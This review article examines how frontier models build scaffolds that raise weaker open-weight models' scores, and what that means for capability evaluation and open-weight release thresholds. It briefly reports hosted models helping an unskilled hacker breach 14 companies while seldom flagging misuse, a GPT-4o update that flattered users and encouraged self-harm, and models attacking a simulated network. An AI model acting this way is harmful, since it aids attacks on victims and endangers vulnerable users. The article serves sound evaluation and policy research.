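# Frontier models building scaffolds for weaker open models on dangerous tasks: evidence, evaluation and release thresholds

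## Scaffolds, elicitation and how one model can build for another

A scaffold consists of the prompts a language model receives while working on a task, the tools it can call, the control code that determines what happens next, and the checks on its output. The same model can score far higher in one scaffold than in another. People still often write scaffolds by hand, but strong AI models can now write them for weaker ones. This matters for safety because many weaker models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, run them and modify them. A developer who tests such a model before release can only use the scaffolds available at the time, and later users may have better ones.

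A harmless example comes from BigToM, a benchmark of two-choice questions about what a character in a short story believes, wants or will do. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 50.3% right when asked directly, which is about chance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the larger GPT-5.5 wrote six separate programs around the small model. Each program identified the type of question, applied fixed rules and checks where it could, and enforced the required answer format. Average accuracy rose to 100% without retraining the small model. Much of this gain came from the code. Rules alone settled about 94% of BigToM questions in the runs that recorded where each answer came from, which included several other builders. Scores obtained this way therefore measure the model and its scaffold together.

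### The basic terms

In this example, GPT-5.5 was the builder model, which writes or revises the scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini was the target model, which runs inside the scaffold and whose performance the test measures. A model can also build a scaffold for itself.

Many papers use "harness" for what others call a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model, and dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. The parts vary between agents. For example, many agents run without a playbook, which is a written procedure given to an agent.

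A model's score can vary widely even between human-written scaffolds. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reproduces leaderboard figures for TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 long command-line tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, passed 13.9% of the tasks in one scaffold and 35.5% in another.

Elicitation is the work that testers or users do after training to get a model's best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, lists scaffolds among the techniques, alongside better prompts, access to tools, and picking the best of several answers. AISI puts effort into elicitation because weak elicitation leads testers to underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)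 aims to find the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of work, including fine-tuning. It acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and doesn't specify how much effort is enough. Frontier-assisted elicitation is elicitation in which a frontier model designs the scaffold for a weaker target model.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score that better elicitation would produce. Nobody knows the best possible scaffold for a task, so a tester can show that the gap is at least a certain size but can hardly show that it has closed. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) credits the idea to AISI, Apollo Research and METR, three organisations that evaluate models. It also illustrates how small shortfalls compound. If nine independent choices in a test set-up each preserve 90% of a model's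 performance, about 39% remains. The paper notes that independence is a simplification, since a good choice in one place can make up for a bad one elsewhere. Readers of published scores often have no way to judge the gap. In the paper's audit of academic papers, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on.

### The loop between builder and target

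The procedures in this literature differ in detail but share an outline. The builder receives a description of the task, a way to run the target, and a small set of sample tasks with known answers. It proposes a scaffold, the target attempts the sample tasks inside it, and the builder uses the scores and errors to revise it. After some number of rounds, the scaffold is frozen. A held-out test then scores the target in that scaffold on tasks that were not used to design it.

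A high score is hard to interpret without a held-out test, because a builder can fit its rules to the samples. In two of the better-known studies, some of the results lack a clean held-out test. Lee and colleagues searched for scaffolds on the 89 TerminalBench-2 tasks and reported final scores on the same 89. They defended this as standard practice for a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the winning scaffolds for answers copied from particular tasks. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set tasks aside and never showed the builder how the target had behaved on them. But it kept a revision only if the score on those tasks did not fall, so the same tasks were used to help select the scaffold and then to grade it. Some inflation is likely in both cases, and neither design allows an estimate of how much. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a later scaffold-search paper, cites a finding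 by Wang and colleagues that the methods they examined brought limited gains on held-out tasks.

### How this differs from distillation and fine-tuning

Distillation is the more familiar way to pass ability from a strong model to a weak one. Developers train the weak model on the strong model's outputs, often by fine-tuning, which is further training after the main training run and changes the model's weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes an early example, Orca, a model of 13 billion parameters fine-tuned on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuning used about 2.5% as much compute as the model's original training.

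A scaffold is text and code added around a model without changing its weights, so the model file on a user's disk stays identical to the one the developer tested and released. Building a scaffold therefore requires the ability to run the target model, which is cheaper and simpler than training it.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with prompt rewriting on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model initially averaged 45.2 over six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, raised the average to 48.9 after 24,000 trial runs. GEPA changed only the prompts, with Qwen3-8B rewriting its own, and reached 54.9 after about 3,900 trial runs on average. Reinforcement learning still scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems, 38.0 to 32.0, so better prompts do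 not replace it everywhere. The two approaches can also be combined. *WHALE* (2026) optimises a model's scaffold and weights jointly, and anyone who holds the weights can do the same.

### Two measures of gain

Two quantities help to separate what a scaffold adds from what a strong builder adds.

Total gain = scaffolded score − unscaffolded score

Builder increment = score with a strong builder − score when the target builds for itself

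On the four benchmarks used by Qian and colleagues, including BigToM, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 with no scaffold, 0.681 with scaffolds it wrote itself, and 0.875 with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5. The total gain is 0.875 − 0.488 = 0.387. The builder increment, which is the gain from using GPT-5.5's scaffolds instead of the small model's own, is 0.875 − 0.681 = 0.194. That is about half of the total, and the small model can get the other half without a stronger model's help.

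Total gain indicates how far a plain test may understate what a model can do in use. The builder increment indicates how much of that gain depends on access to a stronger model, and so whether keeping frontier models away from a misuser would make much difference. This increment may be small, zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues argue that advice from a stronger model may not suit the ways the target fails, and they report gains for three models that each revised their own scaffold. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash, a smaller Google model, also built its own scaffold. It wrote code that blocked illegal moves in 145 text-based games, and with that code it outperformed the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. In a further experiment it wrote the whole playing strategy as code, so no language model had to run during play.

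Both measures depend on the starting point. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on three text-classification datasets. It averaged 27.4% with no worked examples and 48.6% in the best scaffold their builder found, a total gain of 21.2 points. The best human-designed scaffold reached 40.9%, so automated search added 7.7 points to that. The builder increment is unknown because Lee and colleagues tried only one builder and did not have GPT-OSS-120B build its own scaffold. On tasks that require running commands, a model needs some scaffold to make any attempt, so "unscaffolded" has to mean a minimal scaffold, and the size of the gain depends on how minimal it is.

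### How scaffold design became automatic

Most of the ideas about scaffolding and elicitation date from 2023 and 2024, although the results from those years concern models that have long been surpassed. Davidson and colleagues sorted the ways of improving a finished model into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared these enhancements by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much as the enhancement does. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20, while the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

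Those figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on results from other papers, whose authors had reason to pick flattering benchmarks. The evidence on scaffolding was thin, with too little data to estimate the gain from two of the three methods in their summary. The third, a type of agent, had a gain above 10 on one coding benchmark and cost about 80 times as much to run.

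People still wrote most of the scaffolds in that survey. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) automated part of this work. A developer states what each step of a program should do and how to score the result, and a compiler finds prompts and worked examples that raise the score. This raised the score of Llama2-13b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, from 9% to 47% on school mathematics problems.

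In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had one model write whole agents as code, rather than only prompts. GPT-4 wrote the agents, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 to save computing costs. On held-out mathematics questions, the best discovered agent scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best human-designed one. On graduate-level science questions, the lead was only three percentage points, and Hu and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge the questions required. The discovered agents also outscored human-designed ones in most comparisons when run on other models.

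A plan for a new benchmark, also from 2024, proposed scoring one agent by how much it improved another on existing tests, some of them related to cyberattacks and hazardous knowledge. It reported few results. In a small trial, an agent running on GPT-4o wrote prompts that brought a one-billion-parameter model to 40% and 44% accuracy at sorting research abstracts, compared with 0% and 24% for simple human-written prompts. The plan's lasting contribution was to warn that advances in scaffolding take little computing power, so they are easy to reproduce, hard to regulate and likely to spread fast. A large enough advance could turn open models already public, such as Llama 3, into competent agents. The plan argued that developers and regulators could make better-informed decisions if they knew of such advances before a release.

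In July 2025, GEPA showed that a small open model could improve substantially by rewriting its own prompts. Meta-Harness, in March 2026, used a coding agent to run the search: Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was free to rewrite the target's scaffold as a program. The scaffold it found for GPT-OSS-120B also did better on nine classification datasets not used in the search, averaging 73.1% against 67.0% for the model asked directly and 70.2% for the best human-designed scaffold. That 6.1-point gain over the plain model is much smaller than the 21.2-point gain on the datasets used for the search, but it is probably a better guide to how much such a scaffold helps on unfamiliar material. Lee and colleagues think the approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved sharply. More recent work aims for scaffolds that transfer to other tasks. *TransHarness*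 (November 2026) develops scaffolds on one set of tasks and reports gains for strong coding models on separate benchmarks.

### Why open weights make the question pressing

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can respond when someone finds a better scaffold by monitoring inputs and outputs, restricting features and cutting off users. Davidson and colleagues note that such monitoring reduces the need to anticipate every enhancement before release. A developer that releases open weights does not have this control, because nobody can recall the copies on other people's machines, and anyone who has one can keep building scaffolds for it for years.

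The models that build scaffolds keep improving after an open model is released. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025. Opus 4.6, which wrote the scaffold that raised GPT-OSS-120B's classification score, came out in February 2026, so no test at the time of the open model's release could have included it. According to Lee and colleagues, a search for a scaffold takes a few hours, and the method should improve without further work as coding agents improve.

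Davidson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a measurement of dangerous capabilities is a lower bound on what later enhancements could reach. This complicates any release threshold, a level of measured capability above which a developer or regulator says that weights should stay private or be released only under conditions. A model can score below the threshold on the day of release and above it two years later with the same weights. The potential harm depends on the marginal risk, the risk that the release adds beyond what is already available to the same people, who may have better open models by then.

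## Three views on how small open models should be tested

Before releasing a small open model, a developer has to choose a scaffold to test it in, based on a guess about what help later users will have. One view is that the test should assume the best scaffold builder available. Another is that help from a strong model should not count against a weak one, and that testers should consider only what the release adds to existing tools. A third is that testers should assume a stated, limited amount of help and test again as builders improve.

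Few people have argued about frontier-built scaffolds in particular. Most of the arguments come from work on scaffolds in general, fine-tuning or release policy, and applying them to a frontier model that builds scaffolds for a small one requires a further inference.

### Assume the help

The argument for assuming the best available help runs as follows:

1. People who want to misuse a small open model can also use the best builder of the day.
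2. Nobody can recall the weights, so the model will also meet builders that do not exist yet.
3. A score obtained without such help is a lower bound on what the model can do in use.
4. A decision that nobody can reverse should rest on an estimate of the worst case.

So the developer should test the model in the best scaffold that the best builder can produce, and expect even that score to rise.

Some researchers already assume that misusers combine models. The main threat in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) is people who have both a weaker open-weight model without safeguards and a stronger hosted model with them. Not every misuser would need both models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort users into four tiers, from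 ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, to actors with resources comparable to a developer's own. A skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish the result for everyone else. A scaffold could spread the same way, and as text and code it would be easier to copy than a modified model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's ability to recall two of its models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread. It also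 calls worst-case capability tests a crucial step before release, though the tests it describes involve hostile fine-tuning.

Security specialists have made the lower-bound argument most forcefully. The security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo treats an open-weight model's raw capability as a floor. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, says that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the model plus its scaffold, tools and freedom to act. Booz Allen set 18 American and Chinese models to attack a realistic company network. All but one broke in without human help, and Booz Allen judged one of the models capable of carrying out an attack from start to finish. These results rank models against each other, so they do not measure how much a scaffold adds.

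*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, offers more direct support. In it, the security researcher Niels Provos argues that the ability to find software flaws lies partly in the scaffold. He reports finding previously unknown flaws with commercial models and with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from Z.AI. But GLM 5.1 was among the leading open models, so the result is weak evidence about small ones. AISI more cautiously notes that a pass rate alone does not show whether further engineering would let a model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would gain.

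Booz Allen and Provos both discuss scaffolds in general, and Provos built his own. Casper et al. and Tse et al. write mainly about changes to the weights. Casper et al. do note that simple changes, including longer reasoning at run time, can lift a model well above its advertised capability, and they say that researchers poorly understand these "capability overhangs" in open models. Tse et al. want developers to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, which they define by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. But they also include agent engineering among the things professional teams can do, and that would cover scaffold design.

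Tse and colleagues also suggest an easier way to address the same worry, which is to set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, so that a modest score already counts as a warning. The developer then doesn't have to build the best possible scaffold, but someone still has to decide how much lower the threshold should be, and that depends on how much a good scaffold would raise the model's score.

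The main difficulty with assuming the best help is deciding how much help to allow. A builder can put so much into a scaffold that the target model hardly matters, as on BigToM, where fixed rules answered most of the questions. A high score might then reflect the builder's knowledge, and withholding the target's weights would do little to stop others from getting that knowledge.

### Count only what the release adds

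People who hold the opposing view argue that a test should measure what difference releasing a particular model would make, because the release decision is only about whether that model becomes public. Suppose a frontier model builds a scaffold that lifts a small model to a dangerous score. The frontier model supplied the skill, and whoever had access to it could have asked it to do the task itself or put the same scaffold around a model that was already public. Keeping the small model private would have prevented little. Almost any small model would also look dangerous with unlimited help, so the test could no longer distinguish a risky release from a safe one. Proponents conclude that testers should compare a new model with the tools people already have, and that safeguards against this kind of misuse belong on the strong model.

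The first part of this argument comes from Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Musheno describes dangerous capability as a distance and illustrates it with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a specific harm becomes feasible for a specific actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, equipment and access the actor already has, and AI can add missing rungs. A capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The same model can therefore be nearly irrelevant to a novice, who lacks everything else, but important to a laboratory that lacks only one thing.

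CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. An evaluation report should name the harm, the actor, the obstacle that the model removes, and the human and physical constraints that remain. If the actor already has a frontier model that can write scaffolds, the baseline should include that model, and evaluators should count only what the small open model adds. This last point goes beyond CSIS's text, which mentions scaffolds only as one of several reasons why test scores vary.

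The opposite is also possible. A small open model could be all that an actor with a good scaffold lacks, because the actor could run it privately, out of reach of any provider's monitoring.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren argued that open-weight models had become extremely useful for many offensive cyber tasks. They could not yet run fully automated campaigns on request, but they made expert users faster. Uren concluded that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should put more effort into defending computer systems. If Uren is right, one more small model adds little to what attackers can already download.

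Uren's main example is a hacker of questionable skill who used two hosted models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models together flagged only ten violations of their usage policies. This example fits the claim that the danger lies with the strong model, because the strong models did the work directly. It also supports the view that tests should assume help, because a low-skilled attacker got plenty of it from frontier models despite their safeguards. Uren thinks that Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, could now do the same job, but he reports no test of this. The article does not discuss how to test small models or who builds their scaffolds.

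In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave some weight to the same reasoning when it compared GPT-OSS with models already available.

The best reply is that someone misusing the models may need the strong one only once. After it builds the scaffold, the small model can run in it repeatedly on private machines, where no provider can step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the more general risk that open weights allow more people to use and extend existing capabilities for harm without oversight.

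Running costs strengthen the reply to the objection that attackers could have used the strong model directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared costs on cyber tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, solved every time. At list prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets might value that saving even with full access to the better model. The objection therefore holds for a single attempt, but less obviously for a large campaign.

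The comparison with existing tools requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Tse and colleagues, who also favour such comparisons, warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable on its own.

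### Assume bounded help

Evaluators have mostly taken a middle position. They accept that a plain test scores too low and that nobody can test a model with unlimited help. A test can still support a decision if the testers state their assumptions: which builder wrote the scaffold, how much computing the builder and target could use, and what sort of attacker the set-up represents. The result then applies only while those conditions hold, with a safety margin for improvements the testers did not find.

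METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a plausible, moderate amount of further work, without making the tester do all of that work in advance. Testers start with the best scaffold available to them and study the failures that remain on a set of practice tasks. They fix the easy ones, such as bugs or badly formatted answers, or count those runs as successes. They try in good faith to fix the harder failures on the practice tasks, and count any that still occur in the final test as failures.

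At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the result, and someone later checks the projection against the model's actual performance. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It also published a brief report on research that could help set the size of the safety margin.

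METR's guidelines do not specify who builds the scaffold, yet which failures count as hard to fix depends heavily on the builder. The harder ones include cases where the ideal tools would take a lot of labour to create or identify. In 2024 that usually meant human labour. A frontier model that can write and test a new scaffold in a few hours makes some of that work easy, so a failure that was rightly counted against a model in 2024 might now be classed as easy to fix. The same model would then score higher under the same guidelines, which is a good reason to record who built the scaffold along with the result.

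Testers also have to decide which kind of attacker to consider. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly for this purpose, because malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description covers technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. It does not list access to a strong builder separately, although such access could make up for a lack of technical sophistication. A novice with a frontier builder might therefore need a separate category.

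Token budgets greatly affect scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured how performance changed as agents could use more tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. For about 8% of its short cyber exercises, agents succeeded only with 10 million tokens or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that task length to about 14 hours. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores across several budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound.

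*More compute, more capability* concerns frontier models and the computing an agent uses while it works. When a frontier model builds the scaffold, the test also needs a budget for designing it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares attacking and defending security agents, measures capability per dollar. Measuring both budgets in dollars could show whether a particular attacker can afford a given scaffold.

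AISI's comparison of open and closed models is an example of a partly bounded test. It allowed five attempts per short task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI states that it pursued no special elicitation for the open models and so probably underestimated them slightly. The disclosure is useful, but "slightly" is a judgement, since measuring the shortfall would require trying better elicitation.

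Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that cyber tests should allow for an attacker who uses a fixed amount of computing to improve an agent. With eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, costing less than $36, they raised an open-weight coding model's score on a set of security exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score of 58%. The test contained only 36 tasks, drawn from a competition for high-school students. The largest gains came where an attacker could keep retrying, so they partly reflect extra attempts.

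Wei and colleagues limited the budget and ruled out help from a stronger model. They reasoned that outside knowledge would make it harder to tell whether the tested model had contributed to the risk, a concern shared by those who would count only what a release adds. They left outside help to later work. The 40% is therefore a gain that a model can achieve without a stronger builder, and the study does not estimate how much a stronger builder would add.

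Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test the affected parts of a model whenever its training, architecture, tool use, agent capabilities or mode of release changes materially. A better builder from another company would not clearly trigger this rule, because the released model would not have changed. Re-testing with the new builder could still warn defenders and inform the next release.

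The weak point of this approach is the choice of bounds. An attacker need not stay within them, and falling prices make larger budgets affordable every year. A developer who wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose a modest builder and a small budget. Stating the assumptions lets outsiders see that choice and repeat the test with a better builder. They can do this easily once the weights are public, but by then the model has already been released.

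### Where the views part

A large builder increment, meaning that a frontier model's scaffold helps the target much more than one the target builds itself, would raise the stakes of the dispute without settling it. People who think tests should assume this help would see it as proof that plain tests miss a great deal. It would also be taken as proof that the skill comes from the builder, by those who count only what a release adds. A small increment would be harder to reconcile with this second view, because the target could produce most of the gain itself and a misuser would hardly need the frontier model. On harmless tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced about half of its gain itself. If the increment is small, testers could let the target build its own scaffold and save the cost of a frontier builder.

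A gain found on harmless tasks may also not carry over to hazardous ones. A frontier model may refuse to help, or its provider may notice what the user is doing, although the case Uren describes suggests that such safeguards do not always hold in cyber work. The builder also needs feedback on what worked to improve a scaffold. Wei and colleagues point out that success in a cyber task is usually easy to verify. AISI found that extra computing helped most where agents could check their own work, while on a healthcare benchmark every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. If builders depend on feedback in the same way, they should help more in cybersecurity than in biology, where checking a result often requires a slow physical experiment.

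It is also unclear how far the target model's own ability limits what a scaffold can achieve. If the limit is low, even the best builder will fail to make most small models dangerous. That would weaken the objection that every model looks dangerous under unlimited help, and it would make a test with strong help more informative. If the limit is high, or if the scaffold's code can perform most of the task, the objection is stronger. Existing tests often don't distinguish between these cases. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A scaffold seems more likely to remedy poor planning than missing skill.

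The three views differ most on what an attacker could do without the released model. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the leading open models trailed the closed frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months. Attackers can therefore already use open models much stronger than a small new release, which may add risk only by being cheaper or easier to run in private. The most direct test is to have the same builder work with the best comparable public model instead, on the same budget, and see how much of the danger remains.

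## What a stronger builder adds on harmless tasks

The dispute over small open models depends partly on how much a stronger builder adds. Qian and colleagues ran the cleanest controlled study of that question to date. They had different models each build a scaffold for the same small target model, then compared the results. The tasks were short reading puzzles that suit rule-writing unusually well, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

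### How the study worked

The four benchmarks test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Most of BigToM's 1,200 questions depend on whether a character saw something change. Hi-ToM has 1,200 questions about nested beliefs, such as where one character thinks another will look for an object. In some of its stories, the characters deceive each other. MMToM-QA has 600 two-choice questions about a person's likely goal or belief, given a record of their actions. MuMA-ToM has 900 three-choice questions about interactions between people, including what one person believes about another's goal.

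Each builder worked inside a coding agent, in a folder that held the instructions, code for calling the target, and 195 sample questions with answers, 5% of the total. It could write any scaffold, including code that answered questions without calling the target, but it could not search the internet. It was told not to hard-code the sample answers, and that its grade would depend mainly on average accuracy over the four benchmarks and secondarily on how few times it tested its work on the sample. Afterward, a person ran the finished scaffold on the full test set, which the builder had never seen.

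Eight models served as builders. One of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, ran at four levels of reasoning effort, making 11 configurations. The researchers tried most builders in two coding agents and ran each set-up three times, for 72 runs in all. The target was GPT-5.4-mini in 57 runs. In the other 15 it was Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, which is much better than GPT-5.4-mini at these puzzles when neither has help.

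The hidden test's 3,900 questions are all the questions in the four benchmarks, so they seem to include the 195 sample questions. This flaw barely affects the scores. GPT-5.5's scaffolds averaged 0.924 on the sample and 0.875 on the full set, and removing the sample would lower the second figure to about 0.872.

### How much of the gain needs a stronger builder

GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 without a scaffold. It averaged 0.763 over all 57 scaffolded runs, every one of which beat 0.488. The best run, with GPT-5.5 as builder, reached 0.912. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 without a scaffold, so on these puzzles a typical scaffold helped more than switching to the larger model. A scaffold designed by people, including two of the same researchers, raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 0.939. Frontier builders came close to what specialists could already do by hand, and their advantage was mainly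 speed and convenience rather than higher scores.

GPT-5.4-mini's starting score on MMToM-QA's two-choice questions was 0.412, which is worse than guessing. The plain prompt probably led it to misread some questions or to answer in a form that the scoring could not use. All 57 scaffolds enforced the answer format, so part of the total gain likely came from repairs that any careful tester would make. The builder increment is less affected, because both scores it compares include the repair.

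On average, GPT-5.4-mini could get about half of the gain from GPT-5.5's scaffolds by building for itself, but the split varies enormously between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No scaffold | Own scaffold | GPT-5.5's scaffold | Total gain | Builder increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.503 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.019 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.569 | 0.649 | 0.803 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| MMToM-QA | 0.412 | 0.619 | 0.842 | 0.430 | 0.223 |
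| MuMA-ToM | 0.469 | 0.474 | 0.857 | 0.388 | 0.383 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.681 | 0.875 | 0.387 | 0.194 |

On BigToM, GPT-5.5 accounted for only 4% of the gain, and the small model's own scaffolds produced the rest. On MuMA-ToM, the small model's own scaffolds barely helped, and nearly all of the gain required the stronger builder. The "about half" figure therefore averages very different cases, and a different mix of benchmarks would have produced a different share.

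Chance does not explain the increment. Each scaffolded figure averages six runs, and GPT-5.5's worst run (0.820) beat the small model's best run with a scaffold it built itself (0.762). But comparing best runs may be more appropriate than comparing averages, since a determined user would build several scaffolds and keep the best. They could identify it fairly reliably, because accuracy on the 195 samples closely tracked accuracy on the full test (r = 0.96). The increment between the two builders' best runs is 0.150 out of a total gain of about 0.42, or roughly 35%.

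The gain also depends on which model builds the scaffold and at what effort setting. Scaffolds built by Opus 4.7 averaged 0.856 at its highest effort but 0.711 at low effort, only 0.030 above those GPT-5.4-mini built for itself. Scaffolds from OpenAI's Codex-5.3 averaged 0.675, slightly below the self-built ones, and those from Grok-0.1 averaged 0.563, well below them.

### What made some scaffolds better

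Each increase in reasoning effort raised Opus 4.7's average score as a builder, which reached 0.793 at medium effort and 0.807 at high effort. Its scaffolds were roughly twice as long at the highest setting as at the lowest. The number of test rounds on the sample had almost no relation to the final score (r = 0.17). One GPT-5.5 run scored 0.837 after 15 rounds, while another scored 0.872 after two.

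Feedback still mattered within a run. Accuracy on the sample rose by an average of 0.216 from the first recorded attempt to the best. The correlation is weak partly because the number of rounds varied little, since the instructions penalised extra rounds and the median run used five. The study doesn't show what a builder would do with hundreds of rounds. Moving a builder from a neutral coding agent to its own developer's changed the average by 0.013, well within chance.

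The weaker target gained more. The five builders that made scaffolds for both targets raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.488 to 0.750 and Gemini-3.5-flash's from 0.761 to 0.871. Almost all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM. The scaffold lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where it had already been doing well. No scaffold lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score in the matching runs.

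Qian and colleagues attribute this to headroom, the distance between a model's unscaffolded score and a perfect one, which correlated with the gain at r = 0.75. Part of that correlation is arithmetic. The gain is the final score minus the starting score, so models that start lower tend to gain more even if the scaffold brings every model to the same final score. Two targets are also too few to establish a general rule.

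*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern across six target models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Opus 4.6, which solved 74.2% of them at the start, gained at most 2.6 points from a revised scaffold. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model that started at 20.7%, gained up to 19.3 points. Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and had the most room to improve, but gained at most 4.4 points. Room to improve seems to help only if the model is already good enough to use the scaffold.

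### When the scaffold's code replaces the model

For 18 of the runs with GPT-5.4-mini as the target, Qian and colleagues could tell which answers came from code alone. Runs with a larger share of these answers tended to have higher final accuracy (r = 0.72). Code answered 86% of the questions in the best run. In another run, a scaffold built by Opus 4.7 answered essentially all the questions with code and scored 0.879. A far weaker target would have scored about the same in that run, because the scaffold hardly ever called the target.

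In the five recorded runs where GPT-5.5 was the builder, code produced the answers to an average of 89% of the questions, compared with 52% in the five recorded runs where GPT-5.4-mini built for itself. Much of the builder increment therefore probably comes from GPT-5.5 working out how to solve the puzzles and writing the solution as a program.

In two of GPT-5.5's runs, the program it wrote answered most of the questions even on MuMA-ToM, which Qian and colleagues found the hardest of the four benchmarks to reduce to rules. Code answered about 36% of MuMA-ToM questions on average, but in these two runs it answered 98% and 99% of all questions, which is possible only if it answered roughly nine in ten or more of those on MuMA-ToM. The runs scored 0.928 and 0.848 on that benchmark. The large increment on MuMA-ToM therefore doesn't necessarily show that a builder helped the target to reason.

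In other runs, the scaffold did improve the model's own answers. In one run, where Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 built the scaffold, code answered 46% of the questions and the average score was 0.870. Even if all the code's answers were correct, GPT-5.4-mini must have answered at least three-quarters of the remaining questions correctly, compared with about half of all questions without a scaffold. The study's headline averages do not separate improvements in the model's own answers from gains on questions that code answered for it.

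Qian and colleagues argue that finding exploitable structure is a legitimate part of a builder's skill. That is reasonable for comparing builders, but a score that comes mostly from code is weak evidence of what a set of released weights makes possible. One check would be to run the finished scaffold with a much weaker target, or with random guesses in place of the target, and measure how far the score falls. Qian and colleagues' comparison of two targets does not provide this check, because they had builders start afresh for each one.

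A held-out test doesn't solve the problem either. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that depend on a particular task, which fail on new tasks, from shortcuts that depend on the benchmark's set-up, which still work on them. BigToM's questions come from templates, so a rule that fits the templates in the sample will also fit the held-out questions. *Bad Genius* proposes keeping the held-out tasks the same while changing the surrounding set-up. If the gain then shrinks sharply, the scaffold was relying on the original set-up.

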